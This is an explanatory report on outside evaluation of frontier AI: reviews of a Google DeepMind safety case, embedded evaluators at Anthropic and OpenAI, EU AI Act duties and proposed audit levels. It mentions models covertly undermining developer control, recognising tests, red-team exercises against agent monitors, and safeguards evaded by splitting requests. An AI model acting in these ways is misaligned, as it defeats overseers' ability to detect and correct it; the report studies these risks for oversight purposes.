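Google DeepMind's clearest answer to the reviewers was to clarify its main claim before they started. The published review includes no comments from the company on the draft. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, and for being unusually open about the argument's weaknesses.

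The company has since changed how it classifies these abilities. It did so in version 3.1 of its framework, which came out six days before the date on the review and so was not a response to it. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the threshold for stealth and situational awareness was an exploratory critical level. It is now a tracked level with almost the same wording. A model that reaches it needs a residual risk assessment, and the company has stated criteria for accepting that risk. But the threshold is now tied to "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and reaching it does not require a safety case. The framework no longer includes an earlier, higher threshold for models that might undermine human control even under monitoring.

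Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers the tracked level and includes a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. That assessment has sections on scope and key assumptions, both of which the reviewers had found unclear in the earlier case.

### The limits of public documents

Any reader can verify the strongest objections to the Gemini safety case: an undefined term, a claim broader than the argument for it, and sources that do not fully support the premises. The review team noticed many of its objections on first reading, before the structured work began, so a shorter review by experienced people might have found many of the same problems.

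Google DeepMind may have strong oversight, a hazard log and a precise definition of internal deployment that it chose not to publish. The reviewers could say only that the paper did not include them. The company released its tests, so other researchers could repeat them on any model they can use, but not on the company's internal systems.

The review therefore shows that the published argument does not justify its broad conclusion, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to prove the system unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards believing it safe, and they judged the case by a method that one of them had helped to invent. Both choices may have biased the review, but neither affects the objections that readers can check for themselves.

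The reviewers say that with closer contact with Google DeepMind, they might have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing material instead of spending time reconstructing it. They want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, describe the whole system and share confidential evidence with trusted reviewers. They had no power to demand any of this or to change a rating, and they worried that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases.

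## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to share confidential evidence with trusted outsiders. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they can use internal records and systems. People in the field call them embedded evaluators.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss a good deal. A model might do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model runs. Apollo points out that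 tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. The blogger Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. In it, Amodei cites the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

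Both companies also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge as summarised there sets no minimum level of access, so a company could keep it with a much weaker arrangement than the one Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it plausible that OpenAI's programme satisfies the accord, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

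### Who the evaluators are

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team.

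Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership. Its work will include attacking models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. By comparison, METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

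OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | Subject at OpenAI | Known size or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
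| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | First phase; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar conduct | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These projects mostly concern what models do during training and internal use. They may show whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model, something outsiders could hardly check when Astra came out. They will reveal much less about whether Astra's safeguards can stop a determined hacker.

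### The terms compared

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Who sets the scope? | METR controls its methods, but Anthropic can decline requests | The parties agree it; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, only free use of models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
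| Can the company redact? | Yes, for certain sensitive material | It can request redaction of non-public information |
| Can it block or delay publication? | It has no veto | It can ask for delays, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What happens in a dispute? | METR can say publicly whether redactions affected its findings | Transluce can go to executives and a board committee |
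| What are the rules on conflicts? | No equity in Anthropic and no dependence on it | Disclosure and cool-off periods; OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts |

The companies have given up some control. Anthropic no longer has the veto it held over some of METR's earlier reviews. OpenAI's older contracts were even stricter. The contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing and make the terms confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of their results, and some declined payment.

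Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by contrast, describes the evaluator's terms in detail and says Transluce has editorial control of its report. Its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, records of earlier training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. If they ask for more, Transluce will publish what they requested, anything OpenAI refused and how any refusal affected the conclusions.

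Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its terms Transluce cannot publish results about such a model. If Apollo is right about the dangers of internal use, these are the models for which inside access matters most, and the public will hear the least about them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will at least receive the complete report.

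Apollo has agreed not to publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A formal statement is better evidence than a casual remark because the company has to stand behind it. But some of the most useful things employees can offer are doubts, such as a suspicion that a monitor misses certain tasks, and OpenAI may not want to attest to them.

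The companies have reason to be careful about what information leaves their premises. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that knows several AI companies' secrets is an obvious target. OpenAI's use of on-site devices for Transluce's staff is therefore a reasonable precaution.

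### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the fullest example so far of what outside evaluators can produce with inside access. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October and published it on 5 November, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced the October arrangement.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, with about 15 interviews. That is roughly six person-months, compared with four for the review of the Gemini safety case. METR's staff studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, they did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves or ask to, and the access they received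 exceeded their expectations.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded. It is less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

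The estimate depends partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
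| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the overall rate of progress has doubled, AI has added about 0.8 times the old rate and other causes 0.2 times. With the same 80% share, AI has added only 0.24 times the old rate if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, and 1.6 times the old rate if it is 3 times. AI's contribution therefore differs more than sixfold between two speed-ups that would not surprise METR.

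Even so, METR's estimate is more useful than employees' estimates alone. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

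### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

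METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. The benchmark scores it could discuss suggest that progress has sped up, though estimates range from barely faster to nearly three times as fast, depending on the assumptions. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the undisclosed evidence, is almost as uncertain. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but a reader without the undisclosed evidence would probably reach a similar view of the pace.

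The redactions matter more for the causes of the speed-up and for what happens next, because readers cannot check the 80% figure or see the forecasts. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and in a companion review METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But readers cannot see most of the evidence, so METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

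Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the work midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division. The decision is hard to reconcile with Amodei's aim of letting outsiders verify safety practices, although METR could at least tell the public about it.

### Minimum conditions for credible evaluation

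On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set out what its signatories expect of such arrangements. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group. Some employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, but their employers would benefit from better terms.

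The ratings in the table compare the five conditions with the terms that the companies and evaluators have made public.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Largely met for METR, doubtful for Accenture | Largely met for Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several expert organisations covering a range of risks | Largely met | Partly met |
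| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with limited redaction and direct contact with the board | Partly met | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not shown | Not shown |
| Access equal to that of senior employees who assess risk | Nearly met for METR, not for the others | Not met |

Under the letter's first condition, evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it gains if they trust the models. It also plans to invest alongside Anthropic. A firm of its size is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for its survival, which may satisfy Anthropic's own rule against financial dependence, but the letter's condition is stricter.

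Goodfire will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

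Neither company fully meets the condition on openness. The letter allows redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment was broader, and so is OpenAI's right to request redactions from Transluce. OpenAI does better on access to the board, since Transluce can take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

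A company can retaliate against an evaluator without suing it, by not inviting it back. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its recent fundraising gives it some financial security but does not entitle it to further access.

### Objections and replies

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

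OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also presents the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learn informally.

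OpenAI's reply makes sense for a pilot, but it does not address the problem of approved contacts, because an employee who knows of a fault may not want the company to learn that they raised it. Transluce, which plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, says its current access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Gyges considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

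METR's main answer has been to disclose such conflicts and manage them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also publicised the redactions and the cancelled check, which Anthropic probably did not welcome. This is some evidence of independence, but reviewers may still have left out other criticisms because of friendships or hopes of future access. Few people can do this work, and many of them know each other, so a conflict-of-interest rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude most of the best-qualified evaluators.

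Another objection comes from Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Auditors need precise claims and settled methods. AI companies rarely make such claims about the loss of human control, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might seek control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. She argues that the evidence should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

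Her argument counts against heavy redaction even when the evaluator is competent and honest. If METR has misread an ambiguous indicator, only a few people could notice. Anthropic responds that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It argues that trusted evaluators can at least bring outsiders' understanding closer to its own. Releasing sensitive evidence after a delay might address both concerns, since details that would help a rival this year may be of little use in two years. The open letter's limit on how long redactions last would be a step toward this.

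### Influence over ratings and releases

Neither company appears to have given an evaluator the power to change a risk rating or stop a release. Evaluators can disagree, and within limits they can say so in public, but the company decides. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading in this respect, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank cannot end the supervision. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Some proposed laws would change that by requiring companies to admit evaluators.

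OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce comes closest to giving an outside evaluator influence over a release, because the board committee that will receive the full report can review release decisions, and the board can reverse them. An evaluator who found a serious flaw could reach people able to act on it without going through the managers who want to ship the product. But no published rule requires the committee to follow the evaluator's advice, and Transluce's pilot is not a condition of any release.

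Evaluators may have more effect on the controls than on the ratings. METR has taken part in two three-week exercises to attack the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. It reported on the exercise at Anthropic in March and the one at OpenAI in October. Someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny.

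## Residual risk and outside assessors in EU rules

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements that the companies can end. The European Union's AI Act legally requires some outside checks. One set of rules covers "high-risk" AI systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, or act as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Another covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For some high-risk systems, an outside body can refuse the certificate that the provider needs. Developers of the most capable models usually have to bring in outside evaluators, but the developers themselves decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

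### High-risk systems

Under *Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The residual risk from each hazard must be "judged to be acceptable", and so must the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one. The provider has to consider its options in this order:

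1. Design the system to eliminate or reduce the risk, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add controls, where appropriate, for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. Give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

If a hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken career breaks, its provider must try to fix the tool before relying on a human reviewer or a warning in the manual.

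Article 9 sets no maximum for acceptable risk and does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, so the provider makes that judgement first. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This makes it harder to loosen a threshold after a bad result, but the provider can still choose a loose one at the start.

Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so good controls do not take it out of that class. However, a provider can conclude that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it, but no outsider has to approve it first.

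*Article 43* on the European Commission's website sets out who checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements. In some cases a notified body does this, which is an organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider may do so if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
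| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on that law |

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the technical documentation and can get full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model itself only after other reasonable means have failed. If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. After approval, it carries out periodic audits and assesses changes that could affect compliance.

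None of the outside reviewers in the AI companies' cases could refuse approval. Most of the listed uses fall in the second row of the table, where the provider checks its own work. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to these uses, taking into account how well self-checking has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

No one can judge that from experience yet, because the requirements don't apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply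 by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also changes who arranges some third-party assessments. Normally the provider chooses the notified body. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will be responsible for the assessment and entrust it to a notified body. This should make it harder for the provider to pick a lenient assessor, although the provider still pays for the assessment.

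### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reproduces the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

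Each developer writes a framework that defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. In the framework, the developer also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own risk tolerance.

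Before release, the developer must go through a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

The decision in the third step must include a safety margin for the uncertainties that Ziosi and colleagues describe, such as later gains in ability. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), decisions on development, use and release all depend on whether the risk is acceptable. The rule therefore still applies when a company keeps a model for its own staff.

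The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, normally by the time of release. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable, describe the safety margin and state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies publish high-level summaries only when this is needed to reduce risks.

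### When outside evaluators are required

By default, the Code calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The developer has to give them adequate access, which can include:

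- the model's internal activity and its chain of thought
- the raw scores from which it chooses its next word
- the version with the fewest safeguards

Access to a version with few safeguards is more than many outside testers have had, but such a version is mainly useful for measuring capability. The Code does not clearly require evaluators to also attack the safeguards. A developer might therefore meet its duty under the Code with an outside capability test and rely on its own tests to show that the residual risk is acceptable.

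The first exception applies to a "similarly safe or safer" model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, says the new model is compared with one already shown to comply with the Code, based partly on similar benchmark scores. Skipping a long evaluation for a minor update makes sense, but benchmarks can miss important differences. For example, a new version may score the same but have learned to recognise tests. The exception would be safest if developers always compared a new model with one that outsiders had tested, because small differences between successive versions can add up.

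The second exception may matter more at first, because few organisations can do this work. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it again decides how much to allow.

### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. The AI Act still binds non-signatories that offer models in the EU, but they have to show compliance in another way.

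Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and request safeguards, restrictions or a recall, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors.

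These powers will have little effect if nobody has time to examine the Model Reports. When the Code came out, its drafters praised the AI Office's technical staff but said there were too few of them, and supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people.

### A hypothetical model under the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code. METR does not present it as a recommendation, and warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient for their risk tiers. It includes an example of how a developer might use the template, with an invented model and invented test results.

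The template's cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer applies a twofold safety margin, so it treats a model as having reached the tier at four hours. It repeats a quick test each time the effective computing power used in training doubles. If one test gives two hours and the next gives five, the developer treats the model as being in the tier, although its measured ability is still below the official eight-hour threshold.

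Under the template, the developer should have protected the model's weights against most malicious attackers before developing a model at this tier. A company that first learns of the ability from a test is already late in securing the weights, which is one reason the Code includes forecasts. The developer tightens its security and concludes that releasing the model without further safeguards would pose an unacceptable risk.

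It then adds the safeguards that METR suggests. Customers must prove their identity to use the advanced hacking abilities, and a weaker model answers hacking requests from everyone else. The company also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts. METR's earlier *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* lists the weaknesses of these measures. Attackers can disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts, perhaps sent to several models, and monitoring may identify a user only after the harm is done.

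The Code does not say how well the safeguards must work, so the developer decides in advance that fewer than 10% of attempts to get past them may succeed. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the measured success rate must also be below this limit. The developer then hires outside evaluators to test both the model and the safeguards.

| Outside test | Result | Developer's conclusion |
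|---|---|---|
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Solves seven-hour challenges | The safety margin was needed |
| First test of the safeguards | 12 of 100 attempts succeed (interval 6% to 20%) | Unacceptable |
| Second test, after repairs | 2 of 100 new attempts succeed (interval 0.2% to 7%) | Acceptable |

Most of the first 12 successes came from splitting requests, so the developer changed the monitor to examine whole conversations. The model stays in the same capability tier throughout. Only the developer's judgement of the residual risk changes, and that judgement depends on the limit the developer chose. With a limit of 5%, the second test would also have failed. The example does not show that 10% is low enough to prevent serious harm. Showing that would require a risk model like the one in the example safety case.

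The developer's leaders approve the release and send the Model Report to the AI Office. Under METR's template, the developer repeats the full assessment whenever the model or the assumptions behind the decision change materially. It also repeats the assessment for its most capable model at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

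### How company frameworks compare

Real companies' frameworks are less specific than the one in this example. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them for SaferAI against 65 criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

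| Company | Overall score | Risk treatment | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | Yes, through Google |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | No |
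| Naver | 10% | 8% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | Yes |

The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing new methods. Closing the rest would require practices that no company had yet written into a framework.

The evidence is weakest on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is the central question in any re-rating. No company proved that its safeguards against misuse met its own thresholds, and the best score on this criterion was 25%. Amazon scored 50% on the equivalent criterion for security because it verifies some measures mathematically. No company set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify these safeguards, and both kept discretion over whether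 to use it. All 12 companies scored zero on the criterion for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' frameworks, so a company with strong but undocumented safeguards would score badly. A company can also score well for promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from Stelling and colleagues.

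SaferAI also had a stake in the comparison. It had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and three of the study's authors had co-written the risk management framework behind the criteria. The study includes the reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether these ties affected the results.

Some of the study's scores are out of date. It rates Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

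Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU Code, but they did not assess compliance with it. Seven of the 12 companies have signed the safety chapter, and for models it covers they must now explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Their explanations could supply the missing argument about whether safeguards are sufficient, but they will mostly be in reports that the public will not see in full.

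## Proposals for compulsory AI audits

In the EU, developers of the most capable models decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can stay only as long as the companies agree. Some researchers and US lawmakers want to make outside audits compulsory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

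The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Testing one model cannot reveal that a large customer has a version with weaker safeguards, or that the company is training another model the auditor does not know about.

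### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is the degree of confidence an audit can support, given the auditor's access and effort. It is separate from the risk rating, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
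|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with its filters on or off; some documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, logs, safety cases, incident records and staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff and messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
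| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with inspections of hardware at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could easily miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out, or a safety policy that staff ignore.

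AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. They may catch carelessness or selective reporting of good results, but not problems in areas they did not sample or a training run the company hid.

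At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything and follow training runs and releases as they happen. They could conclude that the company had carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size, but the company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is meant to catch even a company that tries to cheat, for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the US and China. Several independent teams would use tamper-evident records, test samples of hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then confirm that the company had kept to limits on training models for dangerous abilities.

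In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice as AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer whose systems are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research last autumn had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and months of work with internal data. But it mainly concerned the pace of research, so it was not an AAL-2 audit of the company's safeguards.

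### How much an auditor has to test

Financial auditors use a formula to decide how much testing they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

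Suppose the inherent risk is 50% and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If the company's controls miss one error in five, the chance that an error remains is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so the auditor's tests can miss half of such errors. If the controls miss half, the chance is 25%, and the tests can miss only a fifth.

Suppose also that a serious error affects 5% of the company's records and the auditor checks records at random. The chance that the auditor misses the error after checking *n* records is 0.95^*n*.

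| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 14 |
| 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 100% (no useful controls) | 10% | 45 |

An auditor who checked only 14 records despite the 50% control risk would have an audit risk of about 12%.

Weaker controls call for more testing in AI audits, as in financial ones, but the risk calculation is hard to apply to AI. Financial auditors can estimate inherent risk from long experience with similar companies, but AI auditors have no such record. Random checks also work better for accounts than for safeguards, because attackers search safeguards for weak points.

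Multiplying the three risks also assumes that the company's controls and the auditor's tests fail independently, which may be as wrong here as it is for a filter and a monitor. If the auditor's tests missed everything the controls missed, the audit risk in the first row of the table would be 10%, twice the target, no matter how many tests the auditor ran.

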